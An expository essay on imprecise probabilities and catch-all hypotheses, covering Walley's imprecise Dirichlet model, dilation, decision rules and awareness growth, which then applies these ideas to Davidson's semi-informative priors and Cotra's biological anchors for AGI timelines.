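A gambler who has tossed a coin thousands of times might give heads a credence of 1/2. She might give the same credence to the claim that a sealed envelope contains a true sentence, even though she knows nothing about the envelope. James Joyce, who used accuracy to argue that credences should sum to one, thinks a single number is wrong for the claim about the envelope. In a passage Elga quotes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

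The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguishes this from poor self-knowledge. A woman may have a definite credence without knowing what it is, just as she may not know her exact weight. Levi claims that even with perfect self-knowledge she might find no single number, and that inventing one would be arbitrary.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment shows that many people treat known and unknown odds differently. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because if red is more probable than blue, "red or yellow" must be more probable than "blue or yellow". Ranges fit both, because red has a known probability of 1/3 and "blue or yellow" a known 2/3, while blue alone could have anything from 0 to 2/3. But people may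 suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the mix, which is how Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the choices without ranges.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's set of probabilities to a committee. Each member has exact credences that fit the evidence and updates them by Bayes' theorem. The person's range for a scenario runs from the lowest credence on the committee to the highest. In the cube factory example, members who favour length, area and volume would together give a range of 1/8 to 1/2.

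A committee can publish its members' separate forecasts instead of averaging them. Averaging can imply a connection between events that no member believes in. Suppose one member gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the events are independent. They put the chance of both events happening at 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. But each event has an average probability of 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both happening would be 1/4, not 5/18.

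### Walley's bag of marbles

The statistician Peter Walley worked out how a range can narrow as evidence arrives. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considers the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. We may not know which colours are possible, so he wants a method whose answers don't depend on how we list them. In his *imprecise Dirichlet model*, the probability that the next case falls in category i has these bounds:

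- lower bound: nᵢ ÷ (N + s)
- upper bound: (nᵢ + s) ÷ (N + s)

N is the number of past cases, nᵢ is the number in category i, and s is a small number that the user chooses. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, interprets s as a number of extra observations whose results are unknown. The lower bound is category i's share of all the observations if none of the extra ones fell in it, and the upper bound is its share if they all did.

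Suppose 2 of 10 earlier tram lines opened more than a year late. With s = 2, the probability that the next one will do the same is between 2/12 and 4/12, or 1/6 and 1/3. If 20 of 100 lines opened that late, the range narrows to 0.196–0.216. With no past cases, the range is 0 to 1.

The model is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions. Each committee member starts with such a distribution, which gives category i an expected share tᵢ and counts for as much as s observations. After N observations, of which nᵢ fall in category i, her probability for the category is (nᵢ + s × tᵢ) ÷ (N + s). The members' values of tᵢ cover every number between 0 and 1, and the formula gives the lower bound as tᵢ approaches 0 and the upper bound as it approaches 1.

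Neither formula depends on the number of categories. The range for "more than a year late" is still 1/6 to 1/3 if the councillor divides the other eight tram lines into "on time" and "up to a year late", or into ten finer groups. The usual extension of equal shares to K categories instead gives (nᵢ + 1) ÷ (N + K), which on the same record is 0.25 with two categories, 0.23 with three and 0.15 with ten.

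The ranges also stay consistent when categories are merged. If another 3 of the 10 lines opened late by a year or less, then a total of 5 were late, and the range for "late" is 5/12 to 7/12. Adding the two separate upper bounds would give 9/12, but that counts the two extra observations twice. Seamus Bradley argues that some imprecise models handle both this kind of invariance and learning better than single probabilities do.

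The model also distinguishes balanced evidence from missing evidence. If two categories start with equal shares, the probability is 1/2 both before any cases are observed and after 100 of each kind. Walley's range is 0 to 1 before any cases and about 0.495 to 0.505 afterwards.

The choice of s determines how quickly the range narrows. Its width is s ÷ (N + s), so it takes s observations to halve it from 1. Bernard recommends an s of 1 or 2, which is small enough to let people learn from observations and large enough to cover several of the single priors that statisticians have proposed for ignorance. With s = 1, the tram range would be 0.18 to 0.27. The user therefore has to choose s instead of choosing how to list the categories, and the choice of s changes the answer less. She also needs repeated cases of the same kind to narrow the range. Nobody can count past civilisations that faced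 Bostrom's three possibilities, so the model gives each possibility a range of 0 to 1.

### Why some ranges cannot learn

Ordinary updating can't narrow a credence in a hypothesis that ranges from 0 to 1, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and new evidence is ten times as probable under one as under the other. A committee member who gave the favoured hypothesis 0.5 moves to 0.91, and one who gave it 0.001 moves to about 0.01. But other members started even closer to 0 or to 1, so the committee still covers everything from 0 to 1. The same happens after any further evidence of this kind.

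Walley accepted the result because he considered complete ignorance a trivial state from which we shouldn't expect useful conclusions, but he noted that priors close to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable results. If the range had been 0.05 to 0.95, the same evidence would have moved it to about 0.34 to 0.99. Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that a range of 0 to 1 is ever a legitimate state of belief.

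His own model avoids this problem because its committee leaves out stubborn people. Members can disagree completely about the next marble, but nobody's initial opinion counts for more than s observations, so their opinions converge with enough data. If s had no limit, there would always be a member whose opinion the data had barely changed. A person who starts with a range of 0 to 1 can therefore learn, provided that she has some idea of how quickly past cases should change her mind.

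Setting a minimum probability offers a similar solution when there are no past cases to count. If a reader considers every set of credences that gives each of three scenarios at least 0.05, her range for each scenario is 0.05 to 0.90. Evidence can move that range, but how far still depends on the minimum she chose.

### Why evidence can widen a range

New evidence can also make a precise credence imprecise, which is called *dilation*. Roger White, who defends equal confidence in evidentially symmetric claims, gives an example with a fair coin. A friend chooses a claim you know nothing about. He writes the claim on one side of the coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up.

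Before the toss, your credence in heads was 1/2. The coin has now landed with the claim face up, and it shows heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. If your credence in the claim ranges from 0 to 1, your credence in heads must now range from 0 to 1 as well. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up. White finds this absurd. If you know before the toss that your credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 whatever you see, it is hard to justify a credence of 1/2 at that point.

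Defenders reply that the result of the toss is relevant to heads for nearly everyone on the committee. A member with a credence of 0.9 in the claim should be 0.9 confident of heads if the person sees the claim, and 0.1 confident if she sees its negation. Only a member with a credence of exactly 1/2 learns nothing about heads. The committee's range of credences in heads is the same in both cases, but nearly every member's credence within that range is different, so the person's full state of belief depends on what she saw.

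This answers the charge that she has updated on something irrelevant, but a practical problem remains. Suppose she owns a ticket that pays $100 for heads and values tickets by their worst case. The ticket is worth $50 to her before the toss and nothing once she has seen the coin, so she would pay to avoid looking. People with single probabilities never expect free information to make their choices worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have tried to preserve part of that guarantee for people with ranges.

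### Choosing when the range leaves a choice open

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 to 0.8 in a claim X. She can have a ticket that pays $100 if X is true, a ticket that pays $100 if X is false, or $40 in cash. Either ticket has an expected value somewhere between $20 and $80. Several decision rules are available:

| Rule | Ticket for X | Ticket against X | $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi: an option must be best for some probability in the range | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
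| Walley: no single alternative may be better for every probability in the range | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Worst case: take the option with the highest minimum expected value | ruled out | ruled out | required |
| Midpoint: act on the middle of the range | allowed | allowed | ruled out |

Levi's rule, called *E-admissibility*, excludes the cash because one of the tickets is always worth at least $50. Walley's rule, which Bradley calls more permissive, allows it because neither ticket beats the cash across the whole range. The worst-case rule gives a definite answer but is very cautious.

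The midpoint rule can lead to a Dutch book. Suppose three exclusive scenarios each have a range of 0.05 to 0.90. The midpoints are 0.475 each and sum to 1.425. Someone who pays $47.50 per scenario for a ticket worth $100 if that scenario is true spends $142.50 and gets back at most $100. Elga had once written that such rules make people bet as if they had precise probabilities. He withdrew this after the philosopher Sarah Moss found a counterexample, and concluded that the midpoint rule was even worse than he had claimed.

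Elga's main argument against imprecise credences involves two bets. Bet A wins $15 if X is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if X is false and loses $10 if it is true. Anyone who takes both makes $5 for certain. Someone with a single credence in X will want bet A if it is above 0.4 and bet B if it is below 0.6, so they will always want at least one. But the woman whose range is 0.2 to 0.8 may refuse A, because its expected value could be as low as −$5, and then refuse B for the same reason. It seems irrational to turn down both when she knows both are on offer. Elga concludes that no plausible rule for choosing makes sense of imprecise credences.

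One reply is that she should choose between plans instead of considering each bet alone. Every probability in her range favours taking both bets over taking neither, so she can rule out any plan that ends with neither. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probability can make reasonable sequences of choices. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Moss even treats choices spread over time as evidence for imprecise credences.

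A woman who follows a plan and has refused bet A must then accept bet B, while her neighbour, who has the same beliefs but was never offered A, may refuse it. This is odd, because B offers both of them exactly the same prospects. It is only a modest objection to planning, since people who commit themselves to plans often have reasons that others lack. Elga's argument shows that a range of probabilities alone doesn't determine what to do, and most defenders of ranges would agree.

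Grading is a bigger problem for forecasters. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) describes a theorem showing that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. For example, if a forecaster's score depended on the most accurate number in her range, she would always report 0 to 1. So a forecaster who wants a score that rewards honesty, as Brier's rule does, still has to report a single distribution.

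### Adding "something else" to the list

A *catch-all* is the scenario "none of the above". Statisticians were using the term by 1959, and the philosopher Abner Shimony later applied it to the possibility that every hypothesis anyone has seriously proposed is false. Some lists, such as the councillor's three scenarios for the tram line, don't need one. Lists of causes, mechanisms and theories are usually different, because we can't show that we have thought of them all. (The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem by asking economists which scenario would be closest.)

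Suppose a doctor assigns credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to diseases A, B and C, and 0.1 to "something else". A test comes back positive. She knows that the probability of this result is 0.2 if the patient has A, 0.1 if B and 0.1 if C. To apply Bayes' theorem, she also needs its probability if the patient has something else, but she has no definite value for this because she hasn't specified what the other disease might be.

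If that probability were 0, "something else" would drop to 0 and disease A would rise to 0.50. If it were 1, "something else" would rise to 0.45 and A would fall to 0.27. Her credence in A after the test could be anything from 0.27 to 0.50. In a 1959 exchange that *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces, the statistician George Barnard complained that as soon as we admit a hypothesis we haven't thought of, we no longer have the sum we need to divide by. He preferred to compare how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. The doctor can still do that for A and B, since A is now one and a half times as probable as B however likely the test result is under "something else".

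Leonard Savage replied that a person can always complete the list with "something else" and, in principle, judge how probable the evidence would be if that were true. Sometimes this is reasonable in practice. If a hospital has records of patients whose illness fitted none of the usual diagnoses, the doctor can check how often those patients tested positive. Without such records, a range of probabilities is easier to defend than a single number.

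Even a rough catch-all is useful when the true scenario may be missing from the list. Suppose the test result has a probability of only 0.001 under each of the three diseases. Without a catch-all, the doctor's credences stay the same, and nothing in them suggests that she has missed the real cause. If she has kept 0.1 for "something else" and thinks an unknown disease might produce the result one time in ten, her credence in an unknown disease rises to 0.92.

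### What the history of science suggests

Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding our grasp*, argues that scientists have routinely failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. His cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. As Votsis puts the argument in a review, the overlooked theories were about as well confirmed by the evidence of the time as the accepted ones. Even if scientists chose well among the theories they had, they could still miss a better one that they hadn't thought of. Stanford expects that scientists today are also overlooking serious alternatives.

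Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, sees this as combining two older arguments: that evidence can fit more than one theory, and that many successful past theories turned out to be false. Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016) turns the reasoning against Stanford, arguing that philosophers have routinely failed to think of serious objections to their own positions, so by the same logic we shouldn't believe Stanford's either.

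Mizrahi's reply works against someone who thinks that unconceived alternatives rule out belief altogether, but not against someone who reserves 10% of her probability for them, because she can do the same when she assesses Stanford's argument. It is harder to say whether 10% is the right amount. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes Stanford's induction as covering "all domains and all historical periods", but a forecaster has little reason to think that a list of budget outcomes is as incomplete as a list of theories of heredity was in 1870.

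Her own record would be better evidence. Suppose a planning office has made ten similar lists of scenarios, and twice something happened that was not on the list. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a probability range of 1/6 to 1/3 for another such miss. If all ten lists had included what happened, the range would be 0 to 1/6, so even a perfect record of that length doesn't rule out reserving a substantial probability for unlisted scenarios. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative model that distinguishes new categories someone has already described from those nobody has described.

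### When someone notices a new scenario

Bayes' theorem doesn't cover what to do when someone thinks of a new possibility. If the doctor had been certain that the disease was A, B or C, updating by Bayes' theorem would leave the probability of disease D at zero forever. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that becoming aware of a new scenario should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged, just as ruling out a scenario by Bayes' theorem preserves the ratios between the remaining ones.

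| | A | B | C | D | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone thinks of D | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | 0.10 |
| D takes 0.06 from the reserve | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| D deserves 0.25, with 0.05 still in reserve | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.156 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In the middle row, the doctor takes D out of the catch-all, so A, B and C don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic treats newly discovered diseases this way. In the bottom row, the reserve was too small, so A, B and C now share 0.70 instead of 0.90, still in the ratio 3 to 4 to 2. The rule doesn't determine D's probability, so the doctor has to judge it from what she knows about D. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) add beliefs about how likely one is to discover unknown consequences, which is close to having a credence in the catch-all.

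Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson accept that the rule is compelling under its advocates' assumptions, but in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* they deny that rationality requires it in general. A new possibility can change how someone should interpret evidence she already has, and then the old ratios should change too.

For example, suppose the doctor originally thought disease B four times as probable as A. The patient then developed a rash, which has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, so the ratio of A to B became 3 to 4. The doctor now considers for the first time that the patient's new medicine could have caused the rash. If the medicine causes rashes in half of patients with either disease, the probability of a rash is 0.8 under A and 0.6 under B. The rash is now much weaker evidence for A, and the ratio of A to B should be 1 to 3.

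It can also be unclear which ratios to preserve. Suppose the doctor believed that B was the only infection the patient could have, so "B" and "an infection" had the same credence. She then learns of another possible infection, D. She can keep the old ratio between A and B or between A and "an infection", but not both, unless D gets zero. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers counterexamples from Anna Mahtani by dividing the change into two stages. The doctor first works out how her old possibilities correspond to the new ones, then decides what credences to give them. This makes the rule easier to state, but much of the difficulty now lies in working out that correspondence.

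### New theories and old evidence

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, combine a catch-all with imprecise credences in what they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments, because nobody knows what an unstated theory predicts. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. They also want the new theory to be able to gain support from evidence that was known before it was proposed.

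Suppose the doctor thinks of disease D only after the positive result on the earlier test, which had probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 under A, B and C. She decides that D should have had 0.05 of the original 0.10 reserve, and that a positive result is 80% probable if the patient has D. Multiplying each disease's prior by its probability of a positive result gives 0.06 for A, 0.04 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.04 for D. If the patient has one of these four diseases, the probability that it is D is 0.04/0.16, or 25%. Adding D doesn't change the ratios between A, B and C, and she still doesn't need to know how probable a positive result is under the remaining catch-all.

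This can be abused, because it is easy to invent a theory that fits data one has already seen. With ordinary updating, a person's predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is on the list and has a positive prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, show that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal does not guarantee this. If a person endlessly adds false theories, each fitted to the latest data, those theories can keep taking probability away from the true one.

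They restore a version of the guarantee by treating old evidence as neutral. A new theory gets credit for past data only to the extent that the person had expected those data. If the doctor had given a positive test a probability of 0.13, D would get about 5% among the four diseases instead of 25%. This keeps her from giving too much weight to a disease that someone invents to fit the chart, but if D is real and the test is good evidence for it, she will have to wait for another test to find out.

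## Priors built from the record of past technologies

Equal shares, minimum shares and ranges of probability suit a forecaster who has little to go on, but she may have more than that. Even if she has no idea how to build a new technology, she knows that people have set out to build many others, and roughly how long they took. A set of past cases used to estimate a new one is called a *reference class*, and its frequencies can replace equal shares as a starting point.

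In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) built such a prior for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began with a conference at Dartmouth. Since then she has heard only how much time, labour and computing power the field has used, and that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson's best guess is that in 2021 she should assign a probability of about 8% to AGI arriving by the end of 2036, though he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

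### Laplace's rule of succession

The calculation starts from a rule of Laplace's. Each year counts as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, with the same unknown chance p of success. Laplace spread probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1.

One can picture p as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each year as another random draw, which succeeds if it is lower than p. The first n years all fail only if p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + 1 failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of another failure after n failures, which leaves

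P(success on the next trial, after n failures) = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

After s successes in n trials, the *rule of succession* gives the next trial a probability of success of (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For example, a hundred A's in a row raise the probability of another A to 101/102. Laplace applied the rule to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The probability of 64 failures in a row is 1/65, and the probability of 80 is 1/81, so the probability of another 16 failures after the first 64 is 65/81. That gives a probability of about 20% that AGI is developed by the end of 2036.

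Laplace's rule of succession, applied in 1956 with one-year trials, would have given AGI a probability of 1/2 in the first year and 10/11 within ten years. The rule leaves out what everyone at Dartmouth knew, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The probability of success within the first ten years is 5/6 with two-year trials and 120/121 with monthly trials.

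As in the cube factory example, the problem comes from spreading probability evenly, which makes the first trial as likely to succeed as to fail, however short the trial is.

### Four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the *first-trial probability* (ftp), her probability of success on the first trial
- the number of *virtual successes* (v), which controls how quickly failures lower her estimate
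- the start date, before which failures tell her little
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year

Someone who uses Laplace's rule reasons as if she had already seen one success and one failure. In Davidson's version, she reasons as if she had seen v successes in v/ftp trials, so that successes make up a fraction ftp of the total. After n real failures, she has v successes in v/ftp + n trials, and her probability for the next trial is

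v ÷ (v/ftp + n) = 1 ÷ (1/ftp + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where ftp is 1/2 and v is 1. If v stays at 1, each trial is a calendar year, and counting starts in 1956, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16 ÷ (79 + 1/ftp).

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 10 years | AGI within the first 16 years | AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 94% | 20% |
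| 1/100 | 9% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The last two columns both cover 16 years, so the difference between them is the effect of the failures. That effect is very large for Laplace's rule and almost zero for a forecaster who began at 1/1000. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon, though it rules out great confidence in early dates. But a forecaster who gives AGI only a 1% chance by 2036 can't attribute that estimate to the 64 failures, because she must have expected from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

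(A reader who starts from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a shorter guide to the report, should know that it gives the first-trial probability as 4%. Davidson's central figure is 1/300, and 4% is roughly the result for 2036.)

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes, v, by asking how much failures should lower someone's estimate of the chance of success on the next trial. If she starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures, her estimate falls to 1/150 if v is 1, to 1/600 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/105 if v is 10. The drop to 1/600 seems too large, since 50 failures are unsurprising when the chance of success is 1/100. The drop to 1/105 seems too small unless she had been very sure how hard the problem was. Davidson settles on values between 0.5 and 1. With v at 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 50% chance of success within the first 299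 trials.

The start date matters less than one might expect. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a brain has, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times, gives 0.2%, but that counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 trials and the estimate is 3.1%.

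### Choosing a reference class

Most of the outcome therefore depends on the first-trial probability. Davidson looks for it in four reference classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
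| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | about ten projects, which can't all be likely to succeed soon | below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | perhaps two so far | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | about 1/170 |

For the first class, the cautious estimate of 1/300 corresponds to a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort, and the optimistic estimate of 1/50 to a 50% chance within 50 years. Davidson considers this class the most informative of the four and the mathematical conjectures the least, although the conjectures have the best data. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and adopts a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess.

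Basing a probability on past frequencies runs into the *reference-class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome's frequency can differ between them. Suppose a councillor wants to know how likely a new tram line is to open more than a year late. Of 10 earlier lines, 2 were that late, which gives 20%. But her contractor built four of the ten, including both late ones, which gives 50%. The smaller class resembles her case more closely but contains only four lines. If she keeps adding similarities, the class eventually contains only her own line.

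The same difficulty is worse for AGI. Reviewers suggested other classes to Davidson, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which have a dismal record. He reasonably answers that no large scientific field works on alchemy, while most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist. But a list of fields that succeeded leaves out the ones that failed, and the cautious estimate is only an attempt to allow for this. Even within his favourite class, the figures range from 1/3000 to 1/50, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 0.5% and 12%.

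A forecaster who gives up equal shares must still choose which past technologies to use for comparison, and the evidence doesn't settle that choice. It is still a better choice to face than how to divide probability equally, because people can use facts to argue about it. If they disagree about whether AGI is more like powered flight or alchemy, they can point to funding, expert opinion and known physical limits. They have no comparable facts to discuss when they disagree about whether to spread probability evenly over length or volume.

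### What counts as a trial

Treating each calendar year as one trial is crude, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required, which is the usual reason for using a log-uniform prior.

He sets the first-trial probability for these new trials by assuming that the calendar-year figures are right for a field that grows at an ordinary pace. He takes that pace to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research seems to have grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained roughly two and a half times as many trials as in an ordinary field. The past 64 years then count as about 159 ordinary years and the next 16 as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300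 per ordinary year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure.

His last definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. That amount was growing even faster, so the central estimate rises to 15%.

### Spreading weight over several models

Someone who can't choose between these models can treat them as a partition and divide her credence among them. Davidson calls these weights a *hyperprior*. Every year without AGI is then evidence about which model is true.

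Suppose she gives equal weight to three first-trial probabilities, with yearly trials from 1956. The update works just like the councillor's after the missed deadline:

| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/3 | 0.12 | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 1/3 | 0.61 | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 1/3 | 0.94 | 56% | 1.5% |

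With the new weights, her overall probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. If she had left the weights at a third each, it would have been 9.5%.

Davidson says he once thought updating the weights was optional, but he changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. For example, suppose Alex gives equal weight to two theories about a button, one on which it makes a sound on half of all presses and one on which it never does. If he never changes these weights, he expects a sound with a probability of 1/4 before every press, so he must give three silent presses in a row a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But that probability must be at least 50%, because he gives a 50% chance to the theory that the button is always silent.

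One of Davidson's models is that AGI is impossible, and including it means that a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster initially gives impossibility 20% and the rest to a model with a single first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises to 23% by 2020, and she gives AGI a 3.2% chance by 2036. At 1/50, the weight is 37% and the chance of AGI is 7.9%. At 1/10, the weight is 67% and the chance of AGI falls to 5.9%. The easier she thought AGI would be if it were possible, the more strongly the long failure to build it suggests to her that it is impossible.

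Davidson's central estimate gives starting weights of 30% each to models based on yearly trials, research effort and computation, and 10% to impossibility. After the update, these weights give a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate, 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, drops the computation models and doubles the starting weight on impossibility. His high estimate, 18% by 2036 and 35% by 2100, puts most of the weight on models whose trials start late and so include few failures.

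He sets these weights by intuition, and by making the central ones equal he reintroduces equal shares at a higher level. His 30% for computation covers three separate models. If he had listed those three alongside the other two and split the same 90% equally among all five, computation would have received 54%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 would have been higher.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used weights differently in a 2020 draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the main obstacle was the computation needed to train such a system and tried to estimate that amount, while Davidson assumed very little about how AI works.

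Each of Cotra's six "anchors" is a hypothesis about how much computation would be enough:

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized neural network on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, with feedback after a medium delay | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after a long delay | 15% |
| Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
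| As much as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10% |

The weights sum to 90%. Cotra left the other 10% unassigned, which makes it a catch-all like the doctor's "something else". The probability of transformative AI in this model therefore cannot exceed 90%, however much computation becomes available. To turn amounts of computation into dates, she forecast how cheap computing would become and how much developers would spend on it.

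Davidson borrowed two of the anchors for his computation models. The evolution anchor requires about 10⁴¹ operations and the lifetime anchor only about 10²⁴, yet the evolution anchor gives AGI the higher probability by 2036, about 17% against 12%. Under the lifetime anchor, AGI should already have had about an even chance of arriving by 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. The failure to build it therefore substantially lowers the probability of success in the following years. For the evolution anchor, Davidson starts counting failures only at 10²¹ operations, so there are hardly any to count.

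A log-uniform prior over the same range gives an even higher probability. From 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ there are 20 factors of ten. If 20% of the probability is set aside for needing more computation than evolution used, each factor gets 4%. By 2020 developers had tried 2.7 of them without success. If the largest training run cost $100 million in 2036 and computing became a hundred times cheaper, they would have tried about another 3.3. Given the earlier failures, the probability of success by 2036 would then be 15%. If the run cost $100 billion, it would be nearly 30%.

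### Is research a series of trials?

Many readers object to the idea of a first trial. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however long they tried, but once generators, vacuum pumps and suitable filaments existed, the invention was close to inevitable. On this view, the chance of success stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, so a model in which the first year is the most promising has the trend backwards.

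Davidson agrees that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. One way he accounts for this is to assume that success requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. If he keeps the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. Requiring more achievements makes AGI less likely in the early decades and shifts some of that probability to the years after 2020.

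This works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. If she knew that three independent steps remained and applied Laplace's rule to each, her 20% would become 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that 997 easy successes give no reason to expect the last three steps to be easy. Still, the example shows that the mild result depends heavily on her not knowing how many steps remain. The point of the light-bulb objection is that we usually know something about which prerequisites are in place.

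One of the report's academic reviewers had a different worry, which also motivates imprecise credences. He would have kept a set of weighted probability measures instead of merging them into one. He also doubted that the models left enough room for things nobody had thought of, and mentioned a government hostile to AI research and a war over a breakthrough.

Whether merging the forecasts does harm depends on how people make decisions. Suppose funding some safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not funding it is worth 1 either way. Five forecasts have equal weight. One gives a probability of 100% that AGI is near, and the other four give 0%. Someone who maximises expected value needs only the merged probability of 20%. Funding is then worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so she doesn't fund the research. Someone who wants to limit her worst regret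 has to see the forecasts separately. Under four of them, funding would leave her 1 worse off than not funding. Under the fifth, not funding would leave her 2 worse off, so she funds the research.

A range built from the failures alone would be too wide to be useful. With s = 2 and 64 failures, Walley's model puts the probability that AGI arrives from 2021 to 2036 anywhere between 0 and 36%. Only the comparison with other technologies narrows that range, and the comparison is the disputed part.

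### What the prior leaves out

Davidson deliberately excluded what AI systems have achieved, expert opinion, and estimates of how far there is left to go, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust for such evidence. His probabilities therefore depend only on the inputs and the passing of time. He calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his central probability of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. It would fall by that much whether AI had stagnated in the meantime or advanced enormously.

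Some of the inputs are out of date too. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now warns that parts of its older publications may be outdated. Davidson later modeled AI progress directly in his work on takeoff speed.

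Cotra could take account of what AI systems were doing, and she moved her dates earlier. Her 2020 draft had a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she changed it to about 2040, partly because she thought it more likely that training on tasks with quick feedback would be enough, and partly because she used a less demanding definition of "transformative".

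## How the list of options changes people's probabilities

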